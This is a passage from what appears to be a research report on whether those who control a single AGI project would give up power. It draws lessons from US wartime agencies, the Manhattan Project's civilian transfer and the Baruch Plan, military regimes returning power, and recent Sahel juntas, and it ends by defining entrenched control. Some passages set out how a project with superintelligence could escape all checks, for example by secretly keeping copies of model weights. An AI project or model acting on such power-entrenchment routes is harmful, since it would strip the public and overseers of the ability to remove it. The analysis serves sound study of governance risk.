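The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not to their old size, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. For the crisis to be the cause, government must also end up larger than it would have become without the crisis. Higgs cared about the scope of government power as well as its spending. Hall and Yonk's *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025) explains the effect through a combination of crisis, ideology and the constraints on government. In its account, people become used to powers that they would once have rejected.

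The four agencies are poor examples of the ratchet, because all of them disappeared. Federal spending also fell, from over 40 percent of national output in 1944 to about 11 percent in 1948, not much above its level in 1940. The ratchet is easier to see in laws and methods. Econlib's *Government Growth* says that wartime powers tended to become embedded in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and gives New York City's rent controls as an example. The winding-up produced one such ruling, *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co* (1947), in which the Supreme Court upheld the merger that created the Office of Temporary Controls, on the ground that war powers do not end when the fighting does. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave the president priority and allocation powers much like the Production Board's. Hastings-Woodhouse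 suggests that a president might use this law to set up a national AGI project.

Bush's office left even more behind. According to the encyclopedia entry on the office, the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health and the Navy's research office took over responsibility for federal research contracts, and the National Science Foundation later joined them. Two laboratories the office funded, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, still operate. Gross and Sampat think the office's most important effect was probably laying the foundation for broad government support of research in peacetime. The skills, the model contracts and the habit of federal funding all survived the office's closure.

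Critics doubt that crises explain much of the growth in government. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also expanding well before 1914, and earlier wars produced a much weaker ratchet than those of the twentieth century, so something else must have changed. An older version of the theory, by Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, concerned only spending. Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that it cannot explain why American spending was stable for so long before 1929 or why it grew steadily after 1953. Sweden is good evidence against Higgs's theory as a general account of big government. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that particular powers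 outlive the emergency that justified them, which is the claim that matters for an AGI project.

### Why Britain kept its controls longer

Britain kept rationing until July 1954, when meat came off the ration. It even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, though bread had not been rationed during the war. Part of the emergency was real, because the country was short of dollars to pay for imported food. But the Labour government elected in 1945 also regarded controls as a fair way to share scarce goods and a useful way to plan the economy. In December 1945 Parliament extended ministers' wartime powers over supplies for five years, and it later renewed them a year at a time. The Conservatives campaigned against controls and won the election of 1951, but they took almost three more years to end rationing.

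British ministries depended on Parliament for money and legal authority as much as the American agencies depended on Congress, but Parliament, unlike Congress, wanted the controls to continue. Outsiders who control an agency's money and legal authority can therefore close it, but they may not want to. Similarly, the partners of an AGI project might have full legal power to end it but keep renewing it, especially if it were paying them or protecting them from a rival.

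The US wartime economic agencies closed because the people they depended on stopped cooperating. Congress withheld legal authority and money, companies took back their executives, and ranchers kept their cattle off the market. The price office could order a butcher to sell beef at a fixed price, but it had no beef of its own to sell. An AGI project that used AI in place of clerks, investigators and eventually suppliers would be much harder to close this way.

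## The atomic bomb project: civilian transfer, failed international control and a broken promise to Britain

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for a single AGI project that succeeds. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and for four years no other country had one. Within eighteen months of the test, the US Army had handed the project to a civilian agency. The government also offered to give up its bombs to an international authority, but in the end it kept them. During the war it had promised Britain a lasting share in the work, but Britain got very little.

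### From the Army to a civilian commission

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to write. It would have given a new commission broad, loosely defined powers over atomic energy, and many scientists expected the Army to dominate the commission. Congressman May allowed one day of public hearings. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the witnesses included General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, and scientists close to the War Department.

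The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website atomicarchive, reports that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer could accept it. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, opposed it. They had accepted military control during the war but now wanted to exchange results freely, and the bill set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking its security rules. They wrote to Congress and the newspapers, and TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of violating the Army's secrecy rules to force a showdown. Senator Arthur Vandenberg stalled the bill and President Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge.

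In a letter reproduced by the Truman Library, Truman asked McMahon for an all-civilian commission and a government monopoly on fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. He signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. By then Congress had restored some provisions the scientists disliked, including severe penalties for spreading secrets and a committee of military officers to advise the commission. The Act also let the armed forces make atomic weapons if the president approved. The physicist Wendell Furry, who had lobbied against military control, complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic* that the final text gave only the appearance of civilian control.

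The Army did not resist the handover. According to Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues (1947), in *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the secretary of war urged the five new commissioners to take over as early as possible. The commissioners first met formally on 13 November, spent two weeks touring the main sites, and took control at midnight on 31 December.

The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 9816* (1946) lists what the Commission received: all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, and the plants, patents, contracts and technical records. Each government agency had to supply an inventory of what it held. The Commission took over a 59,000-acre reservation at Oak Ridge, nearly 400,000 acres at Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The project employed more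 than 5,000 people directly, and its contractors employed another 50,000 to run the plants. Civilian staff transferred with the property, while military officers stayed on loan.

Very little changed inside the organisation, so this was a handover with hardly any dissolution. The commissioners told everyone to carry on as before, made the Army's district engineer their acting deputy general manager and kept Groves as a consultant.

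The armed forces kept considerable influence. Six senior officers sat on the Military Liaison Committee, which the commissioners consulted even about the terms of the transfer, and an officer was to direct the Commission's division for military uses. The Act also let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018), Truman's administration feared that the military might use the bombs too soon, so the Commission kept nearly all of them. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military held nearly all of them, though it still needed presidential authority to use them. Congress didn't have to rewrite the custody clause for this to happen, because it had already left the decision to the president.

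The Army therefore lost less than the inventory suggests. It answered to the same president before and after the transfer, and it could expect to get weapons when it needed them. Both the Army and the new civilian agency depended on Congress for money. The case is good evidence that a government can move a powerful technology between its agencies, but we can learn much less from it about whether the government would give the technology up.

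### International control and the order of the steps

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating over its control before the bomb existed. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944) records that the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world when they met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that September. By the time negotiations began, the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to build one.

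In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the American agency, to propose a system of control. The State Department asked a group of consultants, including Oppenheimer, to design one. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March, concluded that inspecting national programmes would never be enough. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still do research and generate power with safer material. A national plant enriching uranium would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to work out its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its soil.

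Getting from the American monopoly to this arrangement was the hard part. The consultants preferred to leave the schedule to the negotiators. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how the committee supervising them, under Dean Acheson of the State Department, insisted on a chapter about the transition. Vannevar Bush, a committee member and the head of the wartime research office, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its troops home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Acheson wanted the early stages to test whether other countries were acting in good faith. The consultants feared that writing such distrust into the plan would doom it, but they gave in.

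Their chapter put control of raw materials first and left open the date for ending bomb production. It assured American readers that the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down during the transition, and Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch made several changes before he did so on 14 June 1946:

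- No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself from punishment for breaking the atomic rules.
- Punishment had to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and might include atomic attack.
- Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium, with the Authority owning or managing only the dangerous activities.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI, adds that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. The consultants had also put raw materials first, so this was a smaller change than his others. According to *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, the United States would wait until a system of control was working and penalties were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over all its know-how.

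Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and countries that had them would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay.

Neither side could accept the other's plan, because a collapse halfway through would have left it at a disadvantage. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would still have had its bombs, plants and skilled staff, and it would have learned where the Soviet Union found its uranium. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had no bombs, while the Soviet Union would have kept its army and perhaps a secret bomb programme. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared Baruch's plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves,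 and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

This is the commitment problem again, with each side asking the other to take the risk first. Baruch's schedule was divided into stages, like Parliament's grants to William III, but the Soviet Union would have had to make its concessions early and the United States late. A fairer schedule would have matched each Soviet disclosure with an American concession. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is difficult when the two sides disagree about their relative strength and about what each step is worth.

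At the end of 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The commission admitted in 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test.

### Why the talks failed

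Baruch has received some of the blame. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise. Yet Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's agreement. Baruch probably made the negotiations more bitter, but a more flexible delegate would still have faced the problem of who should go first.

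Stalin may never have been willing to agree to international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because Stalin could have started the programme and later traded it away, and Gromyko was speaking decades after the events. In the autumn of 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Soviet Union would accept only periodic visits to declared plants, and its proposals included almost nothing on finding secret ones.

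The American offer was not wholehearted either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. Many officials regarded the bomb as a substitute for the troops they had sent home. They also expected to keep their lead for many years, partly because Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. This expectation gave them little reason to trade their lead for a promise of safety.

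Better diplomacy might not have solved another problem, which was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Wu criticises the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. But if the Soviet Union needed to keep its sites secret, no inspection system could have met that need.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control would have failed even if some of the causes had been absent. That seems right, and it limits what we can infer from the case. It does not prove that international control of a monopoly is impossible, since the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been less hostile to each other. But even with an uncertain lead and sincere supporters of control in its government, the United States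 would not give up its bombs first.

### What Britain was promised

British scientists were among the first to explore the military possibilities of atomic energy. During the war Britain moved its effort into the American project, and two secret documents set out what it would get in return. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 promised a full exchange of scientific research between people working on the same parts of the project. Information about large plants would be shared under case-by-case arrangements, and the American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war. In the Hyde Park record of September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless the two governments ended it by joint agreement.

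In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, describes how this cooperation failed. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials worried about helping to put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued against sharing information with Britain on the grounds that the UN Charter would oblige them to register any new agreement, and that its publication could upset the talks on international control. Canada's representative supported them.

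Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested directly to Truman, who quotes their messages in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs. Truman replied in April 1946 that the phrase in the memorandum was very general. He wrote that nobody had told him it obliged the United States to help build a British plant, and that he would not have signed the memorandum if they had. In June Attlee answered that Britain had concentrated on radar and jet engines during the war because it was confident that American atomic knowledge would be freely available. He pointed out that the two countries were still cooperating well in one field, the joint control of uranium ore. Truman did not reply at once, because Congress was still working on the McMahon Act.

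The Act then made the dispute almost irrelevant by barring the full exchange of information with any foreign country. In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that Britain felt the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947), the ambassador reported replying that his government had no choice under the law.

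Truman had a reasonable case that the United States had not broken the Quebec agreement, which never guaranteed Britain plant designs. The Hyde Park promise is harder to explain away, because Britain had not agreed to end the collaboration, and the passages Truman quotes do not mention that promise. But it was made in a secret note between two leaders, and Congress had never approved it. By then Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office.

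Britain had some bargaining power. Under an interim deal in 1946, the two countries split new uranium ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use while the American programme was running short, so the Americans resumed negotiations in late 1947. The agreement of January 1948, which replaced the Quebec Agreement, gave the United States most of the ore. In return, Britain got information in nine agreed fields, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that in practice the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

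Britain went ahead with its own programme and tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and hydrogen weapons in 1957. In 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build these weapons on its own, Congress changed the law to permit close nuclear cooperation, and the United States resumed sharing nuclear weapons secrets with Britain.

The partners of an AGI project could easily end up in Britain's position. Britain contributed early, when its help was valuable, and accepted a vague claim on future knowledge in return. The United States honoured the parts of the bargain it still needed, above all the supply of ore. A partner would do better to insist on receiving technical information during the project and on legislative approval of the agreement. Even a law would have protected Britain only partially, since a later Congress could have repealed it.

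### Sharing the benefits but keeping the weapons

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. In 1954 Congress replaced the McMahon Act with a law that made it easier to share civilian nuclear technology abroad, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects their nuclear material to check that they are not diverting it to weapons.

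Eisenhower's plan was much more limited than the Authority proposed in 1946, which would have owned the dangerous plants and eventually left no country with a bomb. His plan shared benefits without a handover. It gave other countries reactors, training and fuel but no say over American weapons, so it was much easier for the United States to accept.

Even this carried a risk of proliferation. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States.

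### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, and in the 1940s only enormous plants could produce it. The government could therefore draw up an inventory, and the consultants thought that controlling the mines would control the weapons. The Army no longer had the plutonium it delivered, but an AI project could secretly keep a copy of the model weights it delivered, and no count of what the new holder received would reveal this. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects made in a few factories, but the same chips also do ordinary commercial work. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology.

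The 1946 plan depended on separating dangerous activities from safe ones, which was already difficult. The consultants hoped that "denatured" fuel would be useless for bombs, but they were wrong, and Baruch admitted that the dividing line was "not hard and fast". With AGI, the separation may be impossible, because the same system that designs medicines could also design weapons. An AI version of Atoms for Peace would have to give people the useful abilities without the dangerous ones.

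The bomb was also useful only as a weapon. It could not be used to earn money, run a government department or plan the defeat of a bill in Congress, so it did not help Groves stop the McMahon Act, which he disliked. It did not give the United States a decisive advantage abroad either. Several generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants. But Americans were tired of war, the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army would probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe. A project with superintelligence might face no comparable limits on its power, at home or abroad.

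## When military regimes return power to civilians

An army that has seized the government controls most of the country's weapons, so people at home can rarely force it out. The officials who ran price control and the bomb project had no such protection, so military regimes are a harder test of whether people will give up power that nobody can easily take from them. Many have done so, and military regimes have usually been shorter-lived than other dictatorships.

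### How long dictatorships last and how they end

The political scientist Barbara Geddes classifies dictatorships by who can constrain the leader. In a military regime, a group of senior officers chooses the leader and influences policy. Brazil's generals, for example, consulted one another over each presidential succession. In a single-party or dominant-party regime, a party organisation plays this role. In a personalist regime, one man controls policy, appointments and the security services, whether or not he is a military officer. Idi Amin of Uganda, who had many of his fellow officers murdered, ran a regime of this kind.

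Geddes published her first figures in 1999 and later extended the work with Wright and Frantz. Their *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* covers 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as over when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a different group seizes power, or when insiders change the rules about who can lead. Replacing one dictator with another from the same circle does not count. The lengths in the table come from the 1999 data and the other rows from the later set, as reported in *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014).

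| | Military | Single or dominant party | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of regimes that had ended by 1998 | 9 years | 23 years | 15 years |
| Share that ended by force | 43% | 64% | over 90% |
| Share followed by democracy | 62% | under 45% | 36% |
| Share of transitional elections in which incumbents ran | 19% | 83% | 78% |

More than half of military regimes ended without force, meaning without a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion. In most of these cases, the officers held an election in which only civilians stood. Most exits from military rule involved some bargaining, but formal pacts between officers and civilians were rare. The share of personalist regimes that ended by force is less certain, since another paper by Geddes and colleagues puts it at over 80 percent.

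Geddes's average lengths exclude regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. An earlier scholar who included them found that military rule lasted five years on average. Her averages also exclude regimes that were still in power in 1998. Half of all single-party regimes were still in power then, so their 23-year average understates how durable they are. Failure rates, which include the regimes still in power, give the same ranking. In an average five-year period, 35 percent of military regimes fell, compared with 20 percent of personalist and 8 percent of single-party regimes.

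A bigger dispute is over what counts as military rule. A dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland counts any dictator who has ever served in the armed forces, excluding service in the Second World War. It finds 1,737 years of military rule across all countries between 1946 and 2008, while Geddes and her colleagues find 575. The broader definition is simpler and easier to check, but it puts Amin and the Brazilian generals in the same category.

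The stricter definition also has a drawback. Juntas are usually collegial at first, and Geddes and colleagues observe that military strongmen are "made, not born", in struggles after the coup. If a junta's chairman jails his rivals and stays for twenty years, the regime counts as personalist rather than military. The finding that military regimes tend to leave power therefore follows partly from the definition. It is good evidence that leaders whom colleagues can constrain leave more readily, but it is little help in predicting what a group of officers that has just taken power will do.

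Geddes's examples show how hard it is to predict whether an officer chosen to lead a military regime will make himself a personal ruler. The Chilean junta chose Augusto Pinochet partly because he seemed professional, respectful of rules and uncharismatic, and the Brazilian officers chose Humberto Castello Branco for much the same reasons. Pinochet gave in to the temptation of personal rule, while Castello Branco resisted it.

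### Why officers leave

Most professional soldiers, according to Geddes, care more about the survival and unity of the army than about holding office. Their worst outcome is a civil war in which one part of the army fights another. She illustrates this with a simple game between a majority of officers who would rather stay in the barracks and a minority who would rather govern:

- If the whole army stays in the barracks, the majority gets 5 and the minority 4.
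- If the whole army governs, the majority gets 4 and the minority 5.
- If the minority attempts a coup alone, it gets −20 and the majority 3.
- If the majority governs against the minority's opposition, the majority gets 0 and the minority −10.

The numbers are invented, but their order matters. Each side would rather join the other in its second choice than pursue its first choice alone. While the army is united in government, no faction gains by leaving. When quarrels over policy or the succession threaten to divide it, returning to the barracks together becomes attractive even to officers who enjoyed ruling.

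Geddes models ruling parties with a different game, in which the leader's faction gets a payoff of 10 and its rivals 8 when both hold office, and both get nothing when both are out. Party officials therefore have good reason to settle their quarrels and stay in office.

Officers can also resume their old careers. All but the most senior members of the regime can usually keep their rank and salary, and nervous new governments often raise military budgets. For these officers, H in the earlier inequality, the value of what they have left after handing over, is close to V, the value of keeping control. Members of a personalist ruler's circle have no profession to return to, and the ruler himself may have nowhere safe to go. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death immediately after losing office. Even when democracy followed, only 36 percent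 of personalist leaders escaped these fates, compared with 63 percent of military regime leaders. One likely reason is that personalist rulers lack a professional army or a well-developed party that could outlast them and enforce a promise of immunity.

Military regimes are also sensitive to fairly mild economic trouble, which makes quarrels among officers worse. In the year before military regimes fell, income per person grew by 0.4 percent on average, while in the year before single-party regimes fell, it shrank by about 4 percent. Foreign support matters too. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, point to military and one-party dictatorships that had used great-power rivalry to win support and gave way when the Cold War wound down.

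### Brazil's slow opening

General Ernesto Geisel became Brazil's president in March 1974, ten years after the army took power, and promised a "slow, gradual and secure" relaxation of military rule. One of his reasons was that the units that hunted and tortured the regime's opponents had begun to operate outside the normal chain of command. After a journalist and then a metalworker died in custody in São Paulo, Geisel dismissed the general in charge of the region. In October 1977 he also dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, a hardliner who wanted to succeed him.

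Geisel wanted to control the pace. When the opposition won 16 of the 22 Senate seats contested in 1974, he let the result stand. But in April 1977 he closed Congress for two weeks and changed the electoral rules so that an indirect vote would fill a third of the Senate. At the end of 1978 he gave up the emergency decree that had allowed him to do this. His successor, João Figueiredo, signed an amnesty in 1979 that let exiles return and also shielded torturers from prosecution.

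In 1984 huge crowds in Brazil demanded a direct presidential election, but a constitutional amendment to allow one fell 22 votes short in the lower house. An electoral college would choose the president instead. The regime had designed it and expected to win there, but part of the regime's own party defected, and in January 1985 the college elected the opposition's candidate, Tancredo Neves, by 480 votes to 180. Neves fell ill before taking office and later died, so José Sarney, a former leader of the pro-military party, became president. Brazilians did not elect a president directly until 1989.

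The generals accepted each step partly because the next one seemed manageable. They kept their amnesty and their careers, and the moderate civilians who followed them posed little threat. But this gradual exit took eleven years, during which the regime could still have reversed it.

### The plebiscite Chile's rulers lost

Pinochet had much more personal power than any Brazilian general, and Geddes classifies his regime as a mixture of military and personalist rule. Geddes and colleagues note that Pinochet stayed on active duty, which let him control army promotions and retirements for 16 years. But the navy, air force and police had their own commanders, who sat with an army representative on the junta that passed the laws.

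Chile's 1980 constitution, approved in a vote the regime held without an electoral register, gave Pinochet another eight years as president from March 1981. The commanders would then name a single candidate for the next eight years, and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected him, Pinochet would stay one more year and hold a competitive election. The regime expected to win. The commanders named Pinochet, and on 5 October 1988 he lost by about 56 percent to 44.

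In 1985 the Constitutional Court, which the regime had created, insisted on an independent tribunal to supervise the vote. The opposition also organised its own count, so fraud would have been hard to hide. On the night of the vote, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the "no" side had won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet asked the junta for emergency powers and the other commanders refused. Pinochet had forced out Matthei's predecessor in 1978 with the support of the rest of the junta, but he could not get that support ten years later.

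The date and procedure mattered because people who could obstruct Pinochet had accepted both beforehand. To stay in power after losing, he would have had to break his own constitution openly while the junta was divided. He could also tolerate defeat, because the constitution let him remain commander of the army until 1998 and then become a senator for life.

### Greece and Nigeria

Greece's dictatorship collapsed within days in July 1974. Its leader, the military police chief Dimitrios Ioannidis, backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. The Greek mobilisation was chaotic, and the country faced a war it would probably lose. The senior commanders stopped deferring to Ioannidis and on 23 July invited civilian politicians to take over. Konstantinos Karamanlis, a former prime minister, flew home from Paris and took office that night.

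The army as an institution gained from leaving power, but the dictatorship's leaders did not. In 1975 a court sentenced three leaders of the 1967 coup to death, though the government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment. Ioannidis also received a life sentence. The commanders had sacrificed these leaders to save the army from a disastrous war, and most other officers kept their careers.

Nigeria's military ruler, General Yakubu Gowon, promised civilian rule by 1976, but in 1974 he postponed it indefinitely, and other officers overthrew him the next year. His successor, Murtala Mohammed, set a new timetable. Rebel officers assassinated Murtala in 1976, but Olusegun Obasanjo kept to the timetable and handed power to an elected president, Shehu Shagari, on 1 October 1979. The army seized power again on 31 December 1983.

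The next round of promises went worse. General Ibrahim Babangida postponed the handover several times, then annulled the presidential election of June 1993, which the businessman Moshood Abiola had apparently won. Babangida left office that August, but within three months General Sani Abacha removed the interim civilian government. Abacha jailed Abiola and was preparing to become a civilian president, with the backing of all five legal parties, when he died suddenly in June 1998. His successor, Abdulsalami Abubakar, handed power to the newly elected President Obasanjo within a year.

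Nigerian officers could leave government easily because they had barracks to go back to. But the army kept its weapons and command structure, so it could also easily retake power. Within two weeks of taking office in 1999, Obasanjo retired 93 officers who had held political posts under earlier military governments. The army has not ruled since, although one purge can hardly be the only reason.

### What departing rulers ask for

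Rulers who are afraid to leave often demand guarantees first, such as an amnesty, seats in the legislature, a protected budget, or control over military appointments. These guarantees raise H and can lead to an earlier handover. Without them, moderate officers have more trouble persuading frightened colleagues to give up power.

Chile's guarantees were unusually thorough, and civilians were worse off for them. The parties opposed to Pinochet won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, but nine appointed senators left them without a majority. The armed forces received a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue, regardless of what the elected government thought they needed. The president could not dismiss the commanders. A 1978 amnesty protected people who had killed and tortured during the regime's most violent years. In May 1993 the army put commandos in combat dress on the streets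 near the presidential palace, partly in response to an investigation into payments to Pinochet's son.

Guarantees face the familiar commitment problem in reverse, since the new government has less reason to honour them once the old rulers are weak. Later governments have cancelled many of them:

- Argentina's last junta gave itself an amnesty in 1983, and the new Congress annulled it within weeks. Under pressure from military revolts, later governments limited the trials and pardoned the junta's leaders. Congress and the Supreme Court then removed those protections in the 2000s, and Argentine courts have since convicted more than a thousand people.
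- Turkey's generals wrote immunity for their 1980 coup into the constitution. Voters removed it in 2010, and four years later a court sentenced the former president Kenan Evren, aged 96, to life imprisonment.
- Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005 and repealed the copper law in 2019. Its courts had already found ways around the amnesty, for instance by treating a disappearance as a kidnapping that was still going on.

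Some guarantees last. Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, upheld the 1979 amnesty in 2010. Writing in the late 1990s, Geddes thought the guarantees had mattered less than people expected, because democratic governments had prosecuted only a few people with or without an amnesty. The Argentine trials have made that judgement out of date.

Departing rulers can make a guarantee more believable by keeping some power to punish anyone who breaks it. Pinochet's command of the army protected him better than any written guarantee, but it also let him threaten the elected government. An AGI project's leaders might want similar insurance, such as a working copy of the model, and others would have reason to fear that the leaders would use it to threaten them. Offering safe exile is less dangerous. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders would probably have to offer it to get a personalist ruler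 to give up power, while cutting aid might be enough for a military or dominant-party regime.

### Promissory coups and their timetables

Since the Cold War, officers who seize power have usually promised elections at once. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls these promissory coups. Some of the promises are genuine. In February 2010, soldiers in Niger overthrew a president who was extending his own term. They barred themselves from standing in the elections and handed over to an elected president in April 2011. Four African countries with more recent coups have done less well at returning power to civilians.

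In Mali, the officers who took power in August 2020 announced an 18-month transition. Colonel Assimi Goïta made himself president after a second coup in May 2021. The junta promised a presidential election for February 2024, then postponed it. In July 2025 Goïta approved a law giving him a renewable five-year term without a vote. Six years after the first coup, Mali still had no timetable for a return to elected institutions, according to Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026). In November 2026 Goïta was still meeting his commanders as "President of the Transition", according to Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026).

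Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in September 2022 and promised elections by June 2024. The junta then extended the transition to 2029. In April 2026 Traoré told people to forget about democracy because it "isn't for us", which Firmin (2026), in *Burkina Faso’s Cancelled Democracy*, reads as the end of any intention to restore it. In August the foreign minister told a UN envoy that elections were not urgent anywhere in the alliance of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, according to Amoussou (2026), in *Face à l'envoyée de l'ONU, le Burkina Faso défend la position*.

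Guinea's military ruler held elections, but late and on his own terms. General Mamady Doumbouya seized power in September 2021 and promised to return it to civilians. The transitional charter barred him from running, and he agreed with the regional bloc ECOWAS to finish the transition by the end of 2024. He missed that deadline, and a new constitution in 2025 allowed him to run. In December 2025 he won a seven-year term without a serious opponent. The government dissolved the main opposition parties in March 2026 (Terra Daily, *Guinea ruling party wins landslide in parliament elections*). Doumbouya's coalition and its allies then won at least 100 of the 147 seats in parliament (Reuters, *Guinea president’s coalition wins legislative majority, results show*, 2026). Officials said this vote completed the return to constitutional order, but turnout was low and opposition groups boycotted it.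 allAfrica's *Guineans Denounce 'Electoral Farce' After Low Turnout* (2026) describes their objections.

In August 2023, General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew the Bongo family, which had ruled Gabon for 56 years. The junta planned elections for August 2025 but held the presidential election four months early, in April. Oligui won a seven-year term with about 95 percent of the vote.

A promise to hold elections is therefore much weaker than a promise to leave power. Oligui held the election he had promised in Gabon, won it and stayed in power. Under Geddes's rules, neither that election nor Guinea's presidential vote would count as the end of a regime, because the incumbent won in both countries. In the older military regimes that gave way to civilians, the incumbents seldom ran for election.

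Four countries are too few to establish a general trend, and Mali and Burkina Faso are also fighting jihadist insurgencies. Mali's 2025 law ties the length of the transition to the country's pacification, which gives the junta a reason to stay as long as the war lasts. Outside pressure has also weakened. ECOWAS imposed heavy economic sanctions on Mali in January 2022 and lifted most of them that July in return for the transition timetable the junta later abandoned. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the bloc in January 2025.

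## How control over AGI could become permanent

A project with the only superintelligence might escape most of the dangers that every dictatorship so far has faced. Mali's junta, for example, has set no date for leaving, but other officers could still overthrow it, insurgents could defeat it, and its leader will eventually die.

### What entrenchment means

Control is entrenched when the people subject to it can no longer remove it, however many of them want to. Entrenched control may last forever, or only until an outside force ends it.

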